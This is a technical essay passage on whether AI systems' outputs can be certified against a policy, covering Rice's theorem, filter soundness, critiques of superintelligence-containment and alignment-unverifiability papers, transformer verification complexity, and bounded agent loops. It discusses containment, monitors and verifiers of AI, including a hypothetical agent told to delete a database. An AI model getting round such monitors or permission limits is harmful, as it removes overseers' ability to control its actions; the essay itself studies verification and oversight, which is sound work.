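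The proof reuses the construction behind the program that deletes a database, with results in place of actions. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and choose a program $q$ that has it. For any program $e$, build a new program that first runs $e$ on $e$'s own text and then runs $q$ on the new program's input. The new program has the property exactly if $e$ halts on its own text, so an algorithm that decides the property would also decide the halting set.

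The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text or running time. An algorithm can easily check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines or stops within five steps on a given input.

Whether every output is approved depends only on what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies to compliance. The theorem does not settle the question for generators, because they always stop and the program built in its proof may run forever. But compliance is undecidable even for programs that always stop. The generator that counts steps stops on every prompt, and no algorithm can decide for which programs $e$ it complies.

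A model together with its filter is another generator, so the inclusion question still applies. Its compliance depends on whether the filter is sound, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output. Amer and colleagues prove that if infinitely many strings are forbidden and the model can produce every string, no algorithm can decide from a filter's code whether the filter is sound. For each program $e$, they define a filter that passes an output of $n$ symbols exactly if $e$ halts on its own text within $n$ steps. If $e$ never halts, the filter blocks everything and is sound. If $e$ halts after a thousand steps, the filter passes every output of a thousand symbols or more, including some forbidden ones. An algorithm that decided soundness would therefore also decide the halting set.

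This result holds even for simple policies, such as a ban on one word. An exact filter for that policy takes one line of code, and a programmer can prove it sound. The theorem rules out a universal checker that can correctly decide whether any given filter is sound.

### What three impossibility papers prove

Several papers have used these theorems to argue that nobody can certify advanced AI systems as safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and, if that machine halts, carries out a harmful action.

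The theorem is correct, but their conclusion about superintelligence, a hypothetical intelligence far beyond any human's, needs another assumption. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every program, can receive every program's input, and has some harmful operation in its language. From this they infer that its containment is impossible to compute. But the proof also requires the machine to make the harm depend on how a simulation ends, and a machine could simulate any program and be capable of harm without ever doing so.

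Suppose the machine behaves as in the proof and causes harm whenever a program submitted to it halts. The inclusion question is then easy to answer, because submitting a program that halts at once shows that the machine does not comply. But no algorithm can determine which of the other inputs are harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues also reject formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. They say that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language, one that can express every algorithm, and would take the state of the world as its input. They offer no proof that this makes verification useless. Using a Turing-complete language does not in itself prevent verification. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, which Amer and colleagues cite as an example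 of what the theorems allow, and programmers write kernels in general-purpose languages such as C. The difficulty of specifying harm in an open-ended world is a more serious objection, but it is not a theorem of computability.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be at once sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned system) and fast (it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system). For systems that can simulate every program, Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem. For ordinary feed-forward neural networks, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm handles all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows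 and finite precision, so only the argument about speed applies to them.

Agarwal's other theorem says that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and that an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them. The example is a classifier with one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above $\theta$ and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A verifier that never tests an input between 0.04 and 0.06 cannot distinguish a classifier with $\theta = 0.04$ from one with $\theta = 0.06$.

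However, a verifier that knows the rule would test the input 0.05, and this single test gives the right verdict for every value of $\theta$ except 0.05. Agarwal avoids this in the lower bound by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its tests. A verifier that can read the parameter needs no tests, since it can compare $\theta$ with 0.05. The theorem therefore limits testing a system from outside, but not proofs that use the system's code or parameters, although Agarwal presents it as a limit on every verification procedure.

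*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broadest claims. The paper accepts that exhaustive search can in principle certify one fixed finite system, but holds that a useful certificate must cover all possible finite hardware configurations. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no algorithm can list the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. Many such sentences still have short proofs, for example that every non-empty finite queue has a last member. A developer needs a proof of one sentence about one design, and the theorem does not rule that out.

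The paper also considers systems that rewrite themselves according to a computable rule. It uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. As a corollary, it claims that no algorithm can predict the safety of the next version even for a program known to be safe, and that a safety certificate can last only if the system eventually stops changing what it computes.

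A small example shows that neither claim follows. In this example, a program is safe if its answer to every prompt is either empty or made up only of the letter a. The update rule adds one a to every answer, unless the program's answer to the first prompt is empty, in which case the next version answers b to everything. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will be safe. But if we already know that a program is safe, we can find out whether its next version will be safe by running the program once on the first prompt. A program that answers a to every prompt will next answer aa, then aaa, and so on. It never stops changing, but a short induction proves that every version is safe.

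Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor that can audit a general AI system must be equally general, and so equally impossible to verify. Here Gumbau Mezquita overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. A small program can check a proof about a much more complicated system, if someone or something has found the proof.

### Proofs about one system

The main reply to these papers is that the theorems concern arbitrary programs, while developers want to certify particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

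Undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions, so it cannot show that a particular model is impossible to certify. For one fixed generator and one fixed policy, the question of whether the policy allows every output has a single correct answer. Either an algorithm that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" therefore decides it. This is true even of a program whose outputs are all allowed exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, although nobody knows which of the two algorithms is right.

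Research on small Turing machines illustrates the difference. The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, is to find the longest run that halts among all $n$-state Turing machines that start on a blank tape. Researchers list all the machines of a given size, simulate each one, and look for signs that it will never halt, such as a repeating loop (Quanta Magazine, 2025). No algorithm can find the longest run for every $n$. Alfonseca and colleagues used the five-state case to show how hard the problem is in practice, since about 40 machines remained unsettled when they wrote. Researchers have since settled all of them. According to the bbchallenge wiki's monthly report, *TMBR* (2026), a major computer science conference has accepted the paper that determines the five-state value.

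A developer can also choose a system that is easy to prove things about. Suppose the railway company's assistant picks a departure from the timetable and inserts its time and destination into a fixed sentence. Reading the code is then enough to prove that every reply is approved, however many prompts there are.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) restate Rice's theorem for AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, which later appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). As a general approach, they recommend starting from a finite set of components that provably satisfy a policy and combining them only by operations that preserve compliance. Every system built this way satisfies the policy, and there are infinitely many such systems.

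The argument is sound, but it doesn't identify components and operations of this kind for a policy that matters, which is the hard part. The network example preserves finite running time. If every layer of a neural network takes a fixed number of operations, so does any finite stack of layers. A second example forces an output to lie between 0 and 1 so that users can read it as a probability. Another proposal is to check each output and replace any that fails with an approved default.

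When the number of possible inputs is unlimited, a guarantee that a system halts makes each single output available for inspection, but it does not make it decidable whether all the outputs lie in the approved set. Melo and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that guaranteed halting makes a system's alignment and other properties decidable. The Goldbach program always halts, and so does every generator that counts the steps of a program $e$, yet no algorithm can decide which of those generators comply. The method Melo and colleagues use to check a network also assumes that every input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, which leaves only $2^L$ inputs to test.

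### A machine that set theory cannot certify

Undecidability does not imply that any particular system is impossible to certify. However, every formal proof relies on axioms, and a related result is that for any given set of axioms, there may be a compliant system whose compliance cannot be proved from them.

The generators that count steps show that such systems exist. Suppose a formal theory proves nothing false and an algorithm can check its proofs. If the theory could prove the compliance of every compliant generator of this kind, an algorithm could go through all its proofs in order and list exactly the programs that never halt on their own text, which is impossible. So there is at least one compliant generator whose compliance the theory cannot prove.

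Researchers have built explicit examples for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. One way is to write a Turing machine that goes through all consequences of the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the machine never halts. But set theory cannot prove this, because the proof would also show that set theory is consistent, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

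According to the bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence*, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine that never halts but that set theory cannot prove never halts in 2016, with 7,910 states. The record for the smallest such machine fell to 748 states that same month and to 432 by August 2025. It fell three more times in October 2026, and Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT, reached 230 on October 19. According to the wiki, only some of these results have been formally verified, and the 7,910-state machine depends on a theorem without a published proof. Researchers have settled whether each five-state machine halts, so if the current record is correct, the smallest machine whose halting set theory cannot settle has between 6 and 230 states.

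Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a 4,888-state machine by Yedidia that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. A machine's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove whether it halts. Nobody knows whether set theory can settle Goldbach's conjecture, but it has been proved that set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that the much smaller 230-state machine never halts.

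Each machine that set theory cannot certify can be turned into a compliant generator that set theory cannot certify either. The generator runs the machine for as many steps as the prompt has characters, then prints NO if the machine has halted and OK otherwise. We could also add this test to the railway assistant and have it name a non-existent train if the machine has halted. If set theory is consistent, the altered assistant gives the same replies as the original, but set theory can prove compliance only for the original. Whether we can certify a system therefore depends on how it is built as well as on what it outputs, which supports the advice of Melo and colleagues to design systems so that their compliance can be proved.

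Which machines can be proved never to halt depends on the axioms. If we add the axiom that set theory is consistent, we can easily prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in set theory never halts. Anyone who trusts set theory enough to accept its proofs has good reason to accept this axiom too. But the enlarged theory has unprovable cases of its own. The bbchallenge wiki reports that in February 2026 a contributor called Legion produced a 493-state machine that cannot be proved never to halt, even in set theory with a strong additional axiom about very large infinite sets.

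### Trained models and the programs in the proofs

The impossibility proofs use unusual programs. Rice's construction waits for an arbitrary program to finish before it does anything else. Melo and colleagues describe an adversarial model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so a single pass cannot wait for an arbitrary program to finish. Developers also do not normally train a model to do the opposite of what its verifier predicts.

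A system built around a model can resemble these programs more closely. Melo and colleagues point out that when a developer puts a model in a loop to make an agent, the agent may run forever even though each call to the model stops. Suppose the agent also runs code for its users, and a user asks it to run a program and then delete the database. An agent that obeys behaves just like the programs in the proofs, but the developer can still prevent the deletion with a monitor or by denying the agent permission to delete anything.

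CSER claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is plausible for the machines that set theory cannot certify, which took years of work to shrink. But ordinary programs can also be hard to certify. The Goldbach program contains no trick, and nobody designed the six-state Turing machines that remain unsettled to be difficult. Researchers found them by listing all the machines of that size.

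For trained models, the main obstacle to a proof is probably their lack of readable structure. When engineers verify a kernel, they know what each part of the code is for, and they can build the proof part by part. Training produces billions of numerical parameters with no design specifying what each one is for. CSER accepts that AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice, even though no theorem rules out predicting them.

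Whether all of a model's outputs can be certified depends as much on the policy as on the model. If a policy limits replies to a thousand tokens, the developer can prove compliance from the few lines of code that stop the model at that length, without knowing anything about its parameters. If a policy forbids dangerous medical advice, the developer would need to define dangerous advice precisely and then prove from the parameters that no output meets the definition.

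## What changes when length and precision are bounded

A model that stops after a thousand tokens can produce only finitely many strings, so an exact filter exists for every policy, even one that forbids all false statements of arithmetic. The filter could be a table of every approved string up to that length.

An overseer can settle the inclusion question by trying every case only if prompts and seeds are also limited in length. The Goldbach program has no such limit, but deployed language models normally do. A model's context window, the longest text it can process at once, holds a fixed number of tokens, and its random numbers come from a seed of fixed length. If an algorithm can decide whether any string within the output limit is approved, the overseer could in principle run the model on every prompt with every seed and check each reply.

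### A correct program for every length

For each length limit, there is a program that decides which strings within the limit are approved. But Amer and colleagues prove that if the approved set is undecidable, no algorithm can take a number $n$ and produce a correct program for strings of up to $n$ tokens. If such an algorithm existed, we could decide whether any string $w$ is approved by producing the program for the length of $w$ and running it on $w$.

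The missing information can fit on a page. Suppose an algorithm can list the approved strings, and the overseer knows how many strings of up to 100 tokens are approved. The overseer can read the list until that many strings of up to 100 tokens have appeared, and then knows that every other string within that limit is forbidden. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number has at most 501 digits. But if the approved set is undecidable, no algorithm can compute this number for every length limit.

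Amer and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out an efficient exact filter for any particular system. For example, if the policy bans a list of phrases, the same short program works for outputs of every length.

Without such a program, the overseer has only the table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$ strings of 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph. If there were one computer for each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, and each had tested $10^{18}$ strings per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than $10^{116}$ strings.

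### Why ordinary sampling makes every string possible

To choose the next token, a language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model picks a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks an end token or reaches the length limit. If the arithmetic is exact, every token has a positive probability at every step, because $e^z$ is positive for every number $z$. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is positive too. The model can therefore reply to any prompt with any string within the length limit, and strict inclusion fails unless the policy approves all of them. More training does not help, because it changes the scores but leaves every probability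 above zero.

Most of these probabilities are extremely small. If the scores at each step differ by at most 30, every token has a probability of at least $e^{-30}/100{,}000$, or about $10^{-18}$. For a particular reply of 100 tokens, the minimum is about $10^{-1803}$. Nobody will ever see a reply that improbable, but it still counts as a possible output. There are also so many forbidden replies that their combined probability may be quite high.

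Developers often change the sampling procedure, and *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods as typical. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95 per cent. Both set the probability of every other token to zero, so strict inclusion becomes possible, but it is still hard to prove. The developer would have to show that no sequence of surviving tokens forms a forbidden reply. With $k = 50$, there can be about $10^{170}$ replies of 100 tokens to a single prompt, and the 50 surviving tokens at each step depend on everything written so far.

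Rounding also produces zeros, because computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes how this affects softmax inside a network. The computer subtracts the largest score from all the scores before applying the exponential, so the largest term is exactly 1 and very small terms may round to zero. The same happens when a model chooses its next token. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, $e^{-x}$ rounds to zero once $x$ reaches 104. A random-number generator that starts from a 64-bit seed also limits the model to at most $2^{64}$ different replies to one prompt, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$.

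Almost all of the $10^{500}$ strings are therefore impossible as replies to any given prompt, but nobody chose which ones, and they can differ between computers. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that the result of a sum in floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of storing fractions, can depend on the order of the terms. A forbidden reply that is impossible on one computer may be possible on another that adds the terms in a different order.

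It is therefore more useful for an overseer of a sampled model to ask whether the developer can give forbidden tokens a probability of exactly zero by design, for example by masking them, and how large the violation rate is. The violation rate is the probability that an output is forbidden, under a stated distribution of prompts and random choices.

### Recognisers and the emptiness problem

If a model always picks the token with the highest score, each prompt has exactly one reply, so it makes sense again to ask about strict inclusion, meaning whether every reply lies in the approved set. Theorists have studied how hard this question is to answer for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. At each position in the text, a transformer uses attention to combine information from other positions. It scores those positions and takes an average that gives more weight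 to higher scores.

Most of this theory concerns recognisers, networks that read a string and accept or reject it. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a recogniser rejects every string. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether it accepts at least one, so the two problems always have opposite answers.

Emptiness, the question of whether a recogniser rejects every input, is closely related to the inclusion question. For a model that always picks the top token, we can try to build a recogniser that accepts a prompt followed by a reply if the model would give that reply and the policy forbids it. The policy must be one the recogniser can check, such as a ban on certain words. The recogniser then rejects everything exactly when no prompt triggers a forbidden reply. In the other direction, any recogniser becomes a simple generator if it prints NO when it accepts and OK when it rejects.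 If the policy approves only OK, the generator complies exactly when the recogniser rejects everything. So if emptiness is hard to decide for some class of transformers, the inclusion question is at least as hard for the corresponding generators.

### How hard it is to verify a transformer

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proved that satisfiability is undecidable for a class of transformers modelled on those theorists often study. These networks have exact information about the position of every token, and they use hardmax attention, which averages only the positions that share the highest score.

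The proof uses tiling problems. Each one specifies a finite set of tiles and rules for which tiles may be side by side or one above another, and the task is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with one given tile at the start and another at the end. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles, because the rows of a tiling can record the steps of a Turing machine. Sälzer and colleagues write a tiling as one long string, row after row, and build a transformer that accepts exactly the strings that follow the rules. Two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the string, a third compares the tile with its neighbours, and a fourth combines the results. The transformer accepts at least one string exactly when the tiling problem has a solution.

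This construction works even at logarithmic precision, where the number of bits per stored value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Rows and columns are whole numbers that need no more bits than that.

Satisfiability becomes decidable if inputs have at most $n$ tokens, because we can try them all. For any class of transformers that includes the one whose unbounded problem is undecidable, the bounded problem is NP-complete if we measure difficulty against $n$ itself. If we measure it against the number of digits needed to write $n$, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose positive answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. The complexity is higher under the second measure because a 20-digit $n$ allows inputs of up to about $10^{20}$ tokens.

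Fixed precision makes satisfiability decidable even when input length is unlimited. Sälzer and colleagues consider transformers that store every value with the same number of bits and represent positions by a repeating pattern. If such a network accepts any string, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the network. Any longer string must contain a stretch that we can cut out without changing the verdict, because the network has only finitely many values with which to distinguish strings. This bound puts the problem in NEXPTIME. If the network may represent positions in any way, the problem is still decidable, but it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

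Precision matters in a similar way for learning. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) studies how long the training strings must be for a transformer to handle longer ones correctly. It assumes fixed precision because bounds on this length are uncomputable in the worst case when precision is logarithmic or unlimited.

The 2024 proofs of undecidability and hardness depend on hardmax. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether similar results hold for softmax, which real models use. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, Sälzer and others proved in 2026 that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention if each value has finitely many bits but there is no fixed limit on how many.

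### Inputs too long to test

Bergsträßer and colleagues found an even higher complexity for simpler transformers with unique hard attention, where each attention step copies information from exactly one position. For these networks, emptiness and equivalence (whether two networks accept the same strings) are both EXPSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the network. No algorithm can solve either problem in polynomial time for all such networks, whether or not P = NP.

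The proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues relies on counting. One of their examples is a small program that a transformer can carry out, which accepts only strings that contain a counter running from 0000 to 1111, with a separator after each value. At each separator, the program looks back to the previous separator and checks that the counter has gone up by one. The shortest string it accepts has 16 counter values, and each extra bit in the counter doubles that number. The proof then uses such strings as the rows of a tiling. To compare a tile with the one in the same column of the previous row, the network finds the most recent tile with the same counter value. The resulting networks have size polynomial in $n$, but their shortest accepted string has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For $n = 10$, that is more than $10^{308}$.

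Such a network would reject every input that anyone could give it, even though the set of inputs it accepts is not empty. A similar generator would violate its policy, but only on prompts too long to fit in the universe. This limits the result's relevance to deployed models. If a model's context window holds a million tokens, longer prompts never reach it, so the overseer only has to solve the bounded problem. That problem can still be very hard, but it is in NP when measured against the size of the window.

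The result also does not transfer directly to the softmax attention used in practice. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) says that transformers with unique hard attention can simulate fixed-precision softmax transformers. Anything impossible for transformers with unique hard attention is therefore impossible for fixed-precision softmax transformers, but a proof that the first kind is hard to verify does not show that the second kind is. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes further and says that unique hard attention has no direct connection to softmax attention. In their abstract, Bergsträßer and colleagues describe their result as being about fixed-precision transformers, which is broader than what they prove.

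Worst-case results concern the hardest networks of each size, and the networks in these proofs were built by hand to check tilings. A trained network might be much easier to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters. They give one example, in which every attention step looks only at earlier positions and picks the first of those with the highest score. For these transformers, emptiness is in NEXPTIME. Whether training produces networks with large counters is an open question. Sälzer and colleagues add that their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, which can certify some networks but return no answer for others.

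### What neural-network verifiers can prove

Programs that verify neural networks often stop without an answer, but they can also prove facts about infinitely many inputs at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest that compared seven tools in 2025. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the same label as long as each pixel changes only within a small range.

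The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses the range of the inputs to compute a range for the values in each layer. If the final range satisfies the condition, the condition holds for every input in the region, so the tool does not have to test inputs one by one. If the final range is too wide to settle whether it does, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

The networks in the contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and its problems went from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Among the smaller networks, one for aircraft collision detection had 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and a sentence classifier had 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on how many inputs can vary.

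One set of problems concerns whether a learned generator's outputs lie in an approved set. The generator takes a distance and four random numbers and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network takes the image and estimates the distance. The task is to prove that the estimate always stays close to the requested distance for a small range of distances and random numbers. A proof would cover every image generated from that range, but it would only establish what the second network estimates, and those estimates may be wrong.

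The contest also included two small transformer-based image classifiers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers kept them small because transformers are difficult to verify, and neither classifies much more than 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The task is to prove that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a standard digital image. An older method easily found proofs for some images, and the designers left those images out. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as these networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that transformers remain largely out of reach for formal verification.

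A network's inclusion in the contest shows only that tools were run on it. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, but the organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance. When tools gave different answers, any tool that reported a violation had to supply an input that caused it, and the organisers could check this by running the network on that input. They had no equally simple test for a result that a condition always holds. One tool, SobolBox, bases such results on samples, and its developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

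The conditions in these problems are inequalities between numbers, such as the requirement that one label's score be higher than every other label's. A ban on dangerous medical advice is not stated as an inequality between numbers.

### Models in a loop

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve only problems solvable by a certain type of circuit with a fixed number of layers. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve every problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm. If they are right, a single pass cannot solve all systems of linear equations exactly. The result does not cover a network that reads its own earlier output, as a language model does whenever it adds another token.

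Qiao and colleagues proved that a single fixed-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Rounding makes its representations of positions repeat and small attention weights round to zero. They explain that many earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine use a different network for each maximum input length.

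A loop with a growing external memory removes this limitation. Qiao and colleagues describe an agent that stores a string in its memory. In each cycle, one transformer determines whether to stop and another computes the next change, while simple tools read and write the memory. For any Turing machine, they construct such an agent that carries out one step of the machine per cycle. The transformers have fixed precision, and each call produces only a short output. These agents can compute whatever Turing machines can, so the halting theorem and Rice's theorem apply to them, and no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever produce a forbidden output.

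This proves that suitable transformers exist, but not that trained models behave like Turing machines. Qiao and colleagues also tested trained models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. GLM4.5-air answered 73 per cent correctly in a single request and 83 per cent as an agent with a memory. Even the agent, with that error rate, could not reliably carry out the long programs in the impossibility proofs.

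Every real memory is finite, so in a strict sense no agent is unbounded. Melo and colleagues note that a computer with $M$ bits of memory has only $2^M$ possible states, which makes its behaviour decidable in theory. But checking it this way would take a much bigger computer, and checking that computer would take an even bigger one. It therefore makes sense to treat an agent as unbounded if its design sets no limit on calls or storage beyond the size of the hardware.

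A developer can restore a limit by adding a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of cycles, as Melo and colleagues propose. They give $2^{80}$ as an example of a tractable number of steps, as opposed to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, but a computer running a billion steps per second would take 38 million years to complete $2^{80}$. A limit of 200 calls is more practical. It ensures that the agent stops, so a filter can inspect its final output before anyone uses it. Testing every case is still infeasible, because 200 replies of 100 tokens each can form $10^{100{,}000}$ different records.

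The counter also has to cover any memory that persists between runs. If the agent saves notes and reads them when it restarts, a series of short runs can carry out a computation of any length.

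## Approved sets known only from examples

Many policies are easier to recognise than to write down. Suppose the railway company has an archive of replies that its staff have approved, but nobody has stated what makes a reply acceptable. An overseer can read the whole archive, but it contains no forbidden replies. The difficulty is then finding out which set to check against, rather than checking whether a reply belongs to a specified set.

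Theorists study this situation as a game. A learning algorithm has a possibly infinite list of candidate sets $L_1, L_2, L_3, \ldots$ and can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate, $K$, as the approved set and reveals its members one at a time. The adversary may choose any order and repeat strings, but must eventually reveal every member. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) calls this the noiseless setting because the examples, unlike those in a real archive, include no wrong strings and omit no right ones.

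The game also assumes that the right policy is on the list. No list of this kind can include every decidable set, by a diagonal argument like the one for the halting set. Let $D$ be the set that contains string number $n$ exactly when $L_n$ does not. $D$ is decidable, and it differs from every candidate.

### Identifying the approved set

Mark Gold introduced the oldest version of the game in 1967. After each example, the learner guesses which candidate is the approved set. The learner identifies the set in the limit if, from some step on, its guess is correct and never changes. It gets no feedback and does not have to know when it has reached that step.

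Suppose each candidate set consists of the multiples of some positive integer. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far. If the approved set is the multiples of 6 and the first examples are 24 and 36, the learner guesses the multiples of 12. It switches to the multiples of 6 by the time 6 appears, and keeps that guess.

Even when a learner can identify the approved set from examples, the examples may never prove that its guess is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The learner can guess the second until a string of odd length appears. If the second is the approved set, the guess is right from the start, but no number of even-length strings proves it.

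In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identification in the limit is possible exactly when every candidate on the list has a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a candidate $L_i$ is a finite set of its members such that no candidate containing all of them is a proper subset of $L_i$ (a part of $L_i$ that is not the whole). Tell-tales matter because no example can contradict a guess that is too large. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because every candidate that contains 6 contains all multiples of 6. If the learner has to be an algorithm, it also needs a way to list the tell-tale of each candidate.

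The following list fails Angluin's condition. For each $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, let $N_n$ contain all negative integers and the numbers from 1 to $n$, and let $N_\infty$ contain every integer except 0. If the largest positive number in a finite subset of $N_\infty$ is 40, for example, then $N_{40}$ contains the whole subset and is itself a proper subset of $N_\infty$. If the finite subset has no positive numbers, the same is true of $N_1$. Therefore $N_\infty$ has no tell-tale, and no learner can identify every candidate on this list. Without $N_\infty$, the learner could identify every candidate by guessing $N_m$, where $m$ is the largest positive number revealed so far.

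Most lists of interest fail the condition. Gold had already shown that identification is impossible even for the regular languages.

### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner outputs a string after each example instead of naming a candidate. The learner generates in the limit if, from some step on, every output is an approved string that the adversary has not yet revealed. All candidates must be infinite, so that new strings never run out. The task is trivial for the integer list, because every unrevealed negative number belongs to every candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can generate in the limit for every countable list, including those on which identification fails.

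Trying the candidates in order fails when one that is too large comes early on the list. In this method, the learner outputs strings from $L_1$ until an example contradicts it, then moves to $L_2$, and so on. If $N_\infty$ comes first and the approved set is $N_5$, no example ever contradicts $N_\infty$, and the learner may output numbers above 5 forever.

The algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoids this by looking for critical candidates. A candidate is consistent if it contains every example so far. It is critical if it is consistent and is a subset of every consistent candidate before it on the list. The approved set $K$ eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier candidate that lacks some member of $K$ stops being consistent when the adversary reveals that member. Each critical candidate is a subset of the critical candidates before it, so once $K$ is critical,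 every critical candidate further down the list contains only approved strings. The learner can therefore use the last critical candidate it finds without knowing which candidate is $K$.

Finitely many membership checks cannot establish that one infinite set is a subset of another, so the algorithm compares candidates only on the first $m$ strings in the list of all strings. After the $t$-th example, it proceeds as follows.

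1. Take the first $t$ candidates and drop those that lack any example so far. If none remain, output any string.
2. Choose $m$ large enough for the first $m$ strings to include all the examples, and no smaller than in the previous round.
3. Increase $m$ by one and find out which of the first $m$ strings belong to each remaining candidate.
4. Treat a candidate as critical if, among those $m$ strings, it has no member that an earlier remaining candidate lacks. Select the last such candidate.
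5. If the selected candidate has an unrevealed member among the first $m$ strings, output the first one. Otherwise return to step 3.

This loop always ends. As $m$ increases, candidates can lose critical status but not gain it, so the selection can move to an earlier candidate at most $t-1$ times. After the last move, the loop eventually finds a new string in the selected candidate, because that candidate is infinite. Once $K$ is critical and among the first $t$ candidates, every member of the selected candidate among the first $m$ strings belongs to $K$. The output is one of these members, so it is approved.

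Kleinberg and Mullainathan trace a run in which the first five examples are strings 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12. At that point, the fifth candidate appears to be a subset of the third on the first 12 strings, so the algorithm searches the fifth for a new string. It finds that string 14 is in the fifth candidate but not in the third, which means the fifth is no longer critical. The algorithm then returns to the third candidate and outputs string 15.

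Suppose the integer list starts with $N_\infty$, followed by $N_1, N_2, N_3$ and so on. If 5 is the largest number revealed and the algorithm has reached $N_5$ on the list, it prints only members of $N_5$. If 6 appears later, it moves to $N_6$. When the approved set is $N_\infty$, the algorithm may keep moving forever without settling on the right candidate, but all its outputs are approved.

A learner can prove that an output is approved if it belongs to every candidate set consistent with the examples, as the negative numbers do. An overseer of the integer list could therefore use a filter that passes negative numbers and any positive number up to the largest revealed so far. This filter is sound, but if the approved set is $N_\infty$, it always blocks some approved numbers.

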